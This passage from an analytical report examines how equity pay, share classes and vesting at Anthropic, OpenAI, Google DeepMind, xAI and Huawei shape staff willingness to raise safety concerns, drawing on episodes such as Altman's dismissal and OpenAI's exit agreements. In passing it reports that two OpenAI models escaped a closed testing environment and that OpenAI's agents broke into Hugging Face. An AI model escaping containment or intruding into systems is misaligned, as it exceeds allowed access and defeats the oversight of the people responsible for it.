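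Before the listing, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only when the company allowed it. In 2025 it offered to buy shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to a fifth of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million. Someone with $20 million of shares would have had to keep at least 90% of them.

Some employees may still have to wait to sell their shares after a company lists. Vesting still applies, and employees who report their pay to the website Levels.fyi generally describe a four-year schedule at Anthropic. The banks managing an offering also usually ask existing holders to accept a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, often about six months, because many sales at once could depress the price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an amended filing of November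 10 gave the earliest dates on which more of the restricted shares might become eligible for resale. Even after a lock-up, employees of listed companies can't legally trade on important information that the public lacks, and many companies let them trade only during set periods.

Staff can have turned very little of their wealth into cash in the offering itself. Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Even if every seller had been an employee, this would have been less than 1% of the shares covered by staff awards. Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed that the public had bought 1.127 billion shares. Staff awards cover more than twice that number, so the share price could be sensitive to how many employees sell once they can.

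When staff can sell their shares could affect how they respond to bad news. In an experiment by Rose and colleagues, people were more willing to report wrongdoing when they held stock they could not yet sell. If that applies here, Anthropic's employees have the strongest financial reason to get a hidden problem fixed while their shares are still locked up. An employee who can sell next week has more to gain if the bad news is delayed.

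Anthropic also encourages staff to donate equity to charity. Its early job advertisements offered to match donations three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. An employee with a $10 million grant who donated the maximum matched amount would give $5 million under the early terms, and Anthropic would add $15 million. Under the later terms, the employee would give $2.5 million and Anthropic would add the same amount.

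Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price, this would leave each with about $4 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. People dispute whether a promised donation removes a conflict of interest, since the charity also receives more if the share price rises.

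### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its board has seven seats. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which separate economic rights from voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
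|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, and staff once their awards become shares | Yes | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
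| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most questions put to shareholders and the election of three directors. The founders decide it through their single Class F share whenever they agree among themselves. If staff held a quarter of all Class A shares and voted the same way, they would cast about 12.5% of the general vote. Even with every other Class A holder on their side, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. The filing includes a warning to ordinary shareholders that their votes will usually make no difference to the result.

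There are two exceptions. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A votes, so staff and public investors could decide the outcome. The founders also lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days. Selling or donating stock doesn't end their control, because the Class F vote doesn't depend on how much stock they own.

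The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It dates from 2023, when Anthropic gave it a special class of shares that let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the listing. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

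Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, but together they choose most of its board. An employee with $50 million of equity may have hardly any say in who sits on it. The founders have both a financial stake and votes. If they favoured a risky release, the trustees could in principle replace the directors who approved it without giving up any money of their own.

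In practice the trust's power is indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The charter before the listing helps to reconcile these reports. It required the company to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong. Trustees who objected would then presumably have to act through the directors they had elected.

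In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder, would normally have decided a tied vote.

### Whether staff can help overrule the trust

The employees' Class E stock may give them more influence than their ordinary shares do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The cover of the filing doesn't mention this power, or a threshold or procedure for using it, so for now the claim rests on Mowshowitz's reading. According to the cover, Class E stock carries votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". These could include a vote on changes to the trust.

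Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* already describes an override that would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe because the trust was an experiment and might work badly.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company had not published the trust's details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could ever do something that stockholders opposed. The charter in force in October 2026 did not settle the question. It contained no provision that loops could find for overriding the trust, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops therefore presumed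 that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

If Mowshowitz is right, staff have unusual power because the founders could not remove the trust's check without them. Employees who valued the check could protect it by refusing to join the founders. But hundreds of the people deciding whether to keep a financially disinterested body would have more than $100 million at stake. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model and the founders asked staff to overrule the trust, employees would be voting on their own wealth as well as on safety.

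The required majority would affect which of these possibilities mattered more. If each of 5,300 employees had one vote and the founders needed two-thirds of the votes, about 1,770 people could block a change. If a simple majority were enough, blocking it would take about 2,650. If votes instead depended on the size of awards, early employees with the most to lose would have more influence. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but considers it a body for good governance rather than one concerned mainly with AI safety.

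### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff hold a stake whose value is similarly tied to AI, but they can sell it only when the company arranges a sale. Until October 2025 many of them held "profit participation units", which were claims on profits rather than shares. The company then reorganised as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees share the remaining 47% with other investors, and OpenAI's announcement gave no separate figure for employees.

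New equity is a large part of pay at OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That comes to about $6 billion a year. The average per employee was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, after adjusting for inflation.

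OpenAI also stopped requiring new recruits to stay six months before any of their equity vested. This could slightly reduce what they risk losing by speaking up, because someone dismissed in the first few months would now keep some equity. The change doesn't protect the larger amounts that longer-serving staff are still waiting to receive.

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. The average seller received nearly $11 million. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, which made up about a third of the total. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so buyers could have bought more if eligible holders had wanted to sell. The company followed with a buyback of about $7 billion in 2026.

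Tender offers on this scale could make some of the remaining employees more willing to accept risks to the company and others more willing to challenge them. The employee who declined the risky release in the worked example would have accepted it with more than about $3.3 million outside the company. Someone who has just sold $11 million of stock and still has $10 million may be much less afraid of a commercial setback. The money also makes it easier to resign or to lose a job after objecting to a release.

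Managers have some power over staff because employees must wait for the company's permission to sell their shares. OpenAI decides when a sale takes place and who can take part, and its treatment of former employees led to a dispute in 2024. Employees can't use their shares to change such rules, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace all the company's directors.

Staff can also have influence beyond their formal rights. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision, according to Fortune (2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) also points to heavy pressure from investors. AI developers depend on people whom rivals are eager to hire, so staff can have more influence by threatening to resign together than by holding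 a minority of the votes.

### Shares in a larger parent

Staff at Google DeepMind receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Advertising brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, so the company's value depends much less than Anthropic's on any one AI model. Employees can sell vested shares on the market, subject to insider-trading rules. Alphabet generally grants staff Class C stock, which has no vote, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

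Suppose two engineers each own $2 million of their employer's shares and are deciding whether to press for a month's delay to a model. The first works at a company that sells only AI, where the delay might lower the share price by 5% and cost the engineer $100,000. The second works at a company that mostly sells advertising, where the delay might lower the share price by 0.5% and cost the engineer $10,000. The second engineer has much less to lose from caution, but also less to gain from preventing an accident that would hurt only the AI business.

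News about AI can still sharply change the value of a stake in a diversified company. In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value, after its new chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. An engineer with $2 million of stock would have lost over $150,000. The shares fell partly because investors feared that Google was slipping behind Microsoft, so the episode gave staff as much financial reason to move quickly as to be careful.

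Alphabet's size also gives its shareholders somewhat more reason to care about very large liabilities for harm to outsiders. In Shavell's model, firms take more care when they have more assets to pay for an accident. Alphabet's advertising profits would probably survive a disaster caused by an AI model, and courts could use them to compensate victims. A company whose whole value depends on one model might have much less left. Still, no company could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI.

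Alphabet's shareholders also own part of a competitor. Zinner reports that Google held 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and private sale, before counting the extra shares the underwriters could buy. At the offer price, that stake was worth roughly $170 billion. If a delay at Google DeepMind sent customers to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover a little of the loss through this investment. This slightly weakens the financial reason to race, though the effect on any one engineer is tiny.

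Meta is similar to Alphabet in most respects. Its AI researchers receive shares in a company that earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and they can sell them after vesting. The shares normally carry one vote each, but the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the votes through a class with ten votes per share. Employees of a diversified company can still have large personal stakes. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered Ruoming Pang, who led a team developing AI models at Apple, a package worth more than $200 million over several years. Someone with that much unvested stock could lose a fortune if dismissed, even if no model release moved the share price much.

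Staff at xAI, which develops the Grok models, moved from a specialised company to a mixed one when SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so AI made up about a fifth of the combined value, and the rest came mainly from rockets and satellite internet. According to Cameron, SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. The listing gave staff a market for their shares. Elon Musk, who founded both companies, has long held most of SpaceX's votes.

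A former xAI shareholder's wealth has depended less on Grok's success since the merger. At the valuations used in the deal, if the AI business lost half its value and nothing else changed, the combined company would lose about 10% of its value, whereas shares in a separate xAI would have lost 50%. This should reduce the pressure to release a model early. It could also make xAI's staff less worried about a failure that hurt only the AI business.

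### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips, also trains the Pangu AI models. It says its employees own all of it, which would make it by far the largest employee-owned AI developer. More than 100,000 staff take part in its share scheme. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1%, and a trade union committee holds the rest in its own name.

Employees buy what are often called virtual shares. They receive dividends but can't sell the shares to anyone except the company. Those who leave generally have to sell them back, though some long-serving employees can keep them in retirement. The buyback price follows the company's book value rather than a market price that reflects its prospects, so a successful model benefits staff only as it raises profits, mostly over several years. These employees could therefore face a version of the horizon problem.

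Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that Huawei's virtual shares are a profit-sharing contract, not ownership. Under Chinese law, they wrote, members of a trade union have no claim on its assets, and union officials normally answer to higher union bodies, not to the members. If Huawei's union worked like others in China, the company might in effect belong to the state.

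Huawei rejects this. It says the union is only a legal vehicle for holding the shares, and that participating employees elect a commission of representatives, who elect the board. Ren also has a veto over some matters. Staff elections are more than most AI employees have, but they would give Huawei's staff control only if the staff could nominate rivals to the existing leadership and replace it. We can't tell from Balding and Clarke's legal argument who makes decisions in practice, or from Huawei's account how competitive its elections are.

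The table shows how the stakes differ. Its last column is a judgement based on how much of each company's value depends on AI and whether a market sets the price.

| Developer | Form of stake | Ease of sale | Staff votes | How closely its value follows AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and other awards over listed shares | On the market, after vesting and any lock-up | A minority of the general vote; Class E votes on limited matters | Very closely |
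| OpenAI | Equity in a private company | Only in sales that the company arranges or permits | No power to choose directors | Very closely, but staff realise the gain only at a sale |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shares | On the market, after vesting | Usually none | Loosely, with occasional sharp moves |
| Meta | Meta shares | On the market, after vesting | One per share, but Zuckerberg has a majority | Loosely, with occasional sharp moves |
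| xAI | SpaceX shares | On the market, after vesting and any lock-up | Too few to outvote Musk | Partly |
| Huawei | Virtual shares | Only back to the company | Elect representatives; their real control is disputed | Weakly, through profits |

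## What has happened when equity and safety met at AI developers

Staff at AI developers seldom have to choose openly between their equity and safety, but a few episodes since 2023 come close. None of these episodes has a comparison case, and many of the witnesses had money or a reputation to protect. The clearest evidence that equity can keep people quiet comes from OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned. In the other episodes, money is one of several plausible explanations, and some people with very large holdings have supported measures that could make them poorer.

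### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's directors signed a document dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and the directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. They said little publicly except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

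Fortune (2023) reported that by the following Monday more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The number soon passed 750, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from staff in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) expected the sale to collapse without Altman. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. A private market in OpenAI's shares, where sellers had recently asked for prices valuing the company at more than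 $100 billion, dried up on the day the news broke.

A few employees later said that money had influenced them. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one who told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, and Salesforce had offered to match any OpenAI researcher's pay. But Wccftech reports that one employee doubted Microsoft would compensate staff for the equity they would lose by moving. If it didn't, leaving would have cost them much of the money they wanted to protect.

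Money alone doesn't easily explain why nearly everyone signed. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million if Altman stayed away, and her signature raised the chance of his return by 0.01 percentage points. Signing would then be worth $200 to her on average, so she would lose little by leaving it to her colleagues. This 1/N problem is smaller for those with the most equity, and long-serving employees with a lot to lose did draft the letter. The rest may have needed a reason besides money to sign.

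Distrust of the board gave the signers a reason to object that didn't depend on equity. They wrote that the board's conduct had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had told senior staff that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors either, Courthouse News reported. An employee with no equity could reasonably have objected to losing a chief executive, and perhaps the company, without an explanation.

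The directors had reasons, but staff heard few of them until much later. The reasons came out largely in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company and Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner, testifying in May 2026, described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had set out such concerns in a 52-page memo for the board, much of it based on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Yet Murati was the first to sign the letter supporting Altman. Toner testified that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Some employees might have acted differently had they known.

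Fear and peer pressure probably added signatures too. Toner has said that staff seemed to face a choice between Altman and the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics (Gizmodo). Some told Business Insider that they felt pressured to sign. By the time 750 of the 770 had signed, anyone who refused was one of about 20, and Altman looked likely to return as their boss.

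Sutskever's behaviour is hard to explain by money alone. He disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That was about 1% of the company at its latest valuation. If he held a similar share in 2023, he had roughly $860 million at stake when he voted to dismiss Altman. He had wanted Altman replaced for at least a year and hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

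A few days later, Sutskever signed the employees' letter himself. CTech reports that he testified that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Saving the company also protected the value of his shares, so either motive could explain his change of mind.

These accounts come from people with something to defend. Toner was justifying a decision that failed, and Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI's stock when he testified. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not why employees had signed a letter. Money probably helped start and sustain the revolt, though it is quite possible that most employees would have signed without it.

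The crisis was a poor test of whether equity makes staff accept danger. Some of the directors' complaints about Altman concerned safety, including what he had told them about the company's safety processes, but others concerned his management and his ownership of a startup fund. The board never asked employees to give up a profitable model because it was dangerous. A better test would be whether employees revolted in the same way after a board stopped a release and explained the danger in detail.

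The episode shows that a board's legal power may have little effect if nearly all the staff can leave together. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could face the same difficulty if it used its power against the wishes of employees with far more money at stake.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

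In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which normally belongs to employees whatever they say about the company after leaving.

OpenAI gave people little time to decide. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity. Another refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him it could stop him from selling his equity, which can be almost as bad as losing it when the company is private.

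The clause made criticism far more expensive than share ownership alone would. Suppose a former researcher has $1.7 million of equity and publishes a warning that lowers the company's value by 1%. As an ordinary shareholder, she would lose $17,000. Under OpenAI's agreement, she could lose the whole $1.7 million, even if investors ignored the warning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, expecting to lose his vested equity, which he told *The New York Times* was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. He later learned that he would keep it.

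OpenAI withdrew the threat in May 2024 after the reports caused an outcry, and released most former employees from their promises. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. But most of those who left had signed, so the clause could have worked without the company ever using it.

Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements threatened vested equity. In a court declaration in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused him of lying to employees about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. Whatever Altman knew, people at OpenAI wrote the clause, and others used it in dealing with staff.

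It is hard to tell what criticism the public missed. People with nothing critical to say had every reason to sign an exit agreement, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people OpenAI silenced. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI backed down over the agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn about AI risks. Six of them still withheld their names, and at least some of those six worked at OpenAI, so the exit agreements were not the only thing people feared.

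OpenAI changed its rules for tender offers in the same month. Until then, according to Fortune (2024), it could decide who took part, and it had put former employees at a disadvantage, especially those who had joined competitors. This could discourage people from resigning in protest, because an AI safety researcher's obvious next employer is often another AI developer. CNBC (2024) reported that the company then told shareholders that current and former staff would have the same sales limit. Fortune noted that the change might allow Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI to found a rival, to sell any shares they still had.

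Former employees could also sell in OpenAI's $7 billion buyback of 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. But treating former and current employees equally is only a company policy, and a former employee who wants to criticise OpenAI may wonder whether it will last until the next buyback.

Exit agreements of this kind are weak evidence about employee ownership in general. A company could grant large amounts of equity without such a clause, and it could also make a cash payment conditional on silence. But equity that can't be sold freely is especially useful for securing silence, because the company keeps some control over it for years after the employee leaves.

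### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts had when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024.

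Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic equity. He had been there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of it vested, according to Mills's (2026) Axios interview, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The size of his grant isn't public, but a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would yield $500,000 after six months. Coxon could have waited two more months, collected his share, and then made the same criticisms.

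Leaving when he did made Coxon more credible. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered a common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him a slight reason to damage Anthropic, its competitor, but he criticised OpenAI for the same thing. Having that equity may also have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic equity.

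Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a dangerous fault, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he didn't think the safety work at either company was fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it. His resignation was therefore more a protest against the whole industry, which he said he was leaving, than a report of wrongdoing made at the expense of his shares.

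Mills mentions several other researchers, particularly at Google, who spoke out and resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter about a world in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*. How much equity either of them had, and whether it had vested, isn't public.

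If most critics do speak only after vesting, some may be waiting for the money, in which case vesting delays warnings. Others may need several years inside a company before they become alarmed or have enough standing to be heard, and by then part of their equity has vested anyway. Vested shares can also pay for a period of unemployment. Nobody has compared resignation dates with vesting dates, which would help to separate these explanations.

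More surprisingly, two current employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that people there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. According to paddo, Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

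They wrote this about ten weeks before a stock market listing that would make many of their colleagues very rich, which is not what we would expect if equity simply silenced people. However, Anthropic had always described AI as dangerous, and its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who already know about these risks have little reason to sell when an employee repeats the warning. They might have had more reason to sell if an employee had told them that a particular model had failed a particular test.

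Amodei also published a plan to keep building. He and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about what to do. A financial stake could affect an expert's judgement about what to do more easily than it could make the expert deny the danger. An employee with $50 million of shares may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and also find it easy to believe that the safest course is for her own company to stay ahead. Anthropic's leaders believed much the same when the company was small and its shares were worth far less, so money can't be the whole explanation.

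### Hiring people who would accept a loss

Anthropic tries to find out whether applicants care more about its mission than its share price. One candidate recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*). This was in a culture interview that every candidate takes.

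Not all applicants are asked the same version of the question. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them, and other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the interview process. Posts on Blind, a site where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

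Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter. Most of the earliest staff came from the AI safety community and joined when the shares might well have ended up worthless. Someone who joined in 2026 could expect a valuable grant at a company about to go public. Oyer and Schaefer's work on why firms grant options suggests that equity attracts people who are optimistic about the share price, and they may not be the people most willing to see it fall.

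An interview is a weak way to detect this because applicants can easily guess the acceptable answer. One applicant wrote on Blind that he had admitted he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Anyone who reads the post can avoid his mistake. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). By asking such a question, the company may reject some honest people and hire others who have rehearsed. Asking could still be useful because it tells new staff that the company might one day make such a choice, so they are less shocked if it does.

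People who have worked at Anthropic disagree about how well its culture has survived. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company describe a struggle to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and is trying to start a "race to the top on safety". Rapid growth usually changes a company's culture however it pays its employees, so these accounts don't show that equity caused the struggle.

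Anthropic's actions at its own expense are better evidence than what applicants say. In October 2026 Amodei listed decisions from the previous year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. They included strict filters against help with biological weapons, a delay to the powerful Mythos model, support for California's AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that such steps cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

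Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled some other items better.

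The cost of even the most principled decisions can be hard to establish. Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, but its Claude app then became the most popular in the American app store, as Mills points out. Senior leaders made these decisions, which show that people with billions of dollars of stock will sometimes approve a costly precaution, but not whether ordinary employees asked for it, opposed it or had any influence.

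### Staff who opposed profitable decisions

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). They published the letter after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, and they did so even though they could lose a lot of money if the industry slowed.

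But a company would lose much less from a slowdown that applied to every developer than from slowing down alone. Suppose a three-month pause would lower a developer's value by 10% if its competitors kept going, but by only 2% if they all paused together. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $2 billion in the first case and $400 million in the second. He might sincerely support a general pause and still refuse to delay his own company's next model. The letter is good evidence that a large stake doesn't stop people from calling for regulation, but weaker evidence about what they would do at work.

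The signers were also a minority. Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ more than 9,000 people, so fewer than one in eight of their staff signed, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter to bring back Altman. The comparison is limited because the 2023 letter came when employees feared their company would collapse within days, while the 2026 letter was about national policy. Many who didn't sign in 2026 may have agreed with the aim but not with the method.

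Former employees have gone further and opposed a change that could have made their shares more valuable. OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, which would have made the business more attractive to investors. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief opposing the change in Musk's lawsuit. Others called the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission in an open letter to California's attorney general (Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

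OpenAI announced the following month that the nonprofit would stay in control. The decision can't be credited to the former employees alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also examining the plan. The amount of OpenAI equity each former employee still held isn't public, but those who held some were arguing against their own financial interest. They spoke less than a year after OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to their vested shares, and some might have stayed silent if it had still been in force.

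Employees of more diversified companies risk less of their own money when they protest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The signers risked their careers much more than their savings. Many owned shares in Alphabet, but the contract was tiny compared with the company's advertising revenue, so losing it would have almost no effect on the share price.

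Leaving in protest can even be profitable. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Each founder now has shares worth many times what most people could have earned by staying. They couldn't have known this in 2021, and they gave up secure, well-paid jobs. But competition for AI researchers is now so strong that well-known researchers who resign over safety can usually expect good offers elsewhere, or money to start a company. Losing unvested equity therefore deters them less than it would deter an administrator with the same number of shares.

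Protesting from inside the company is riskier, especially for someone who gives information to outsiders. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He says he was fired for sending the board a memo about weak security, while the company says he leaked information. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), in late September 2026 the company fired three more researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

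OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Neither the company nor the researchers had publicly explained what information the three had shared, though Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. The information may have had nothing to do with a safety incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

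The law would probably not protect them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote in a post that Nolan quoted that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or their own managers, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three. Dismissed employees normally lose any unvested equity as well as their salary, and at OpenAI the equity could easily be worth more.

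## Proposals to change how AI staff are paid and protected

An employee who challenges a profitable release may risk both her job and a fortune in shares. Some reformers want to change what these employees own, so that they lose less money if a release is delayed. Others want to protect or reward employees who speak up, or give them more power over release decisions. AI developers have tried only a few of these ideas, though several have been used for longer in other industries.

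| Proposal | Record at AI developers | Record elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity for staff who assess risk | No known case | Auditors can't own shares in the companies they audit |
| Donating equity | Pledges and matched gifts at Anthropic | Common among wealthy founders |
| Capping what equity can pay | OpenAI, from 2019 to 2025 | Very rare in startups |
| Equity that pays only if AI turns out well | None | None |
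| Long deferral, and taking back pay after misconduct | Little beyond ordinary vesting | Banks, especially since 2008 |
| Pay tied to safety measures | Microsoft, for senior leaders and computer security | Many large companies, for social and environmental targets |
| Whistleblower law written for AI | California, since January 2026 | Long-standing laws in finance and other industries |
| More votes for staff | Limited votes at Anthropic; disputed ones at Huawei | German boards, worker cooperatives |

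### Cash for staff who assess risk

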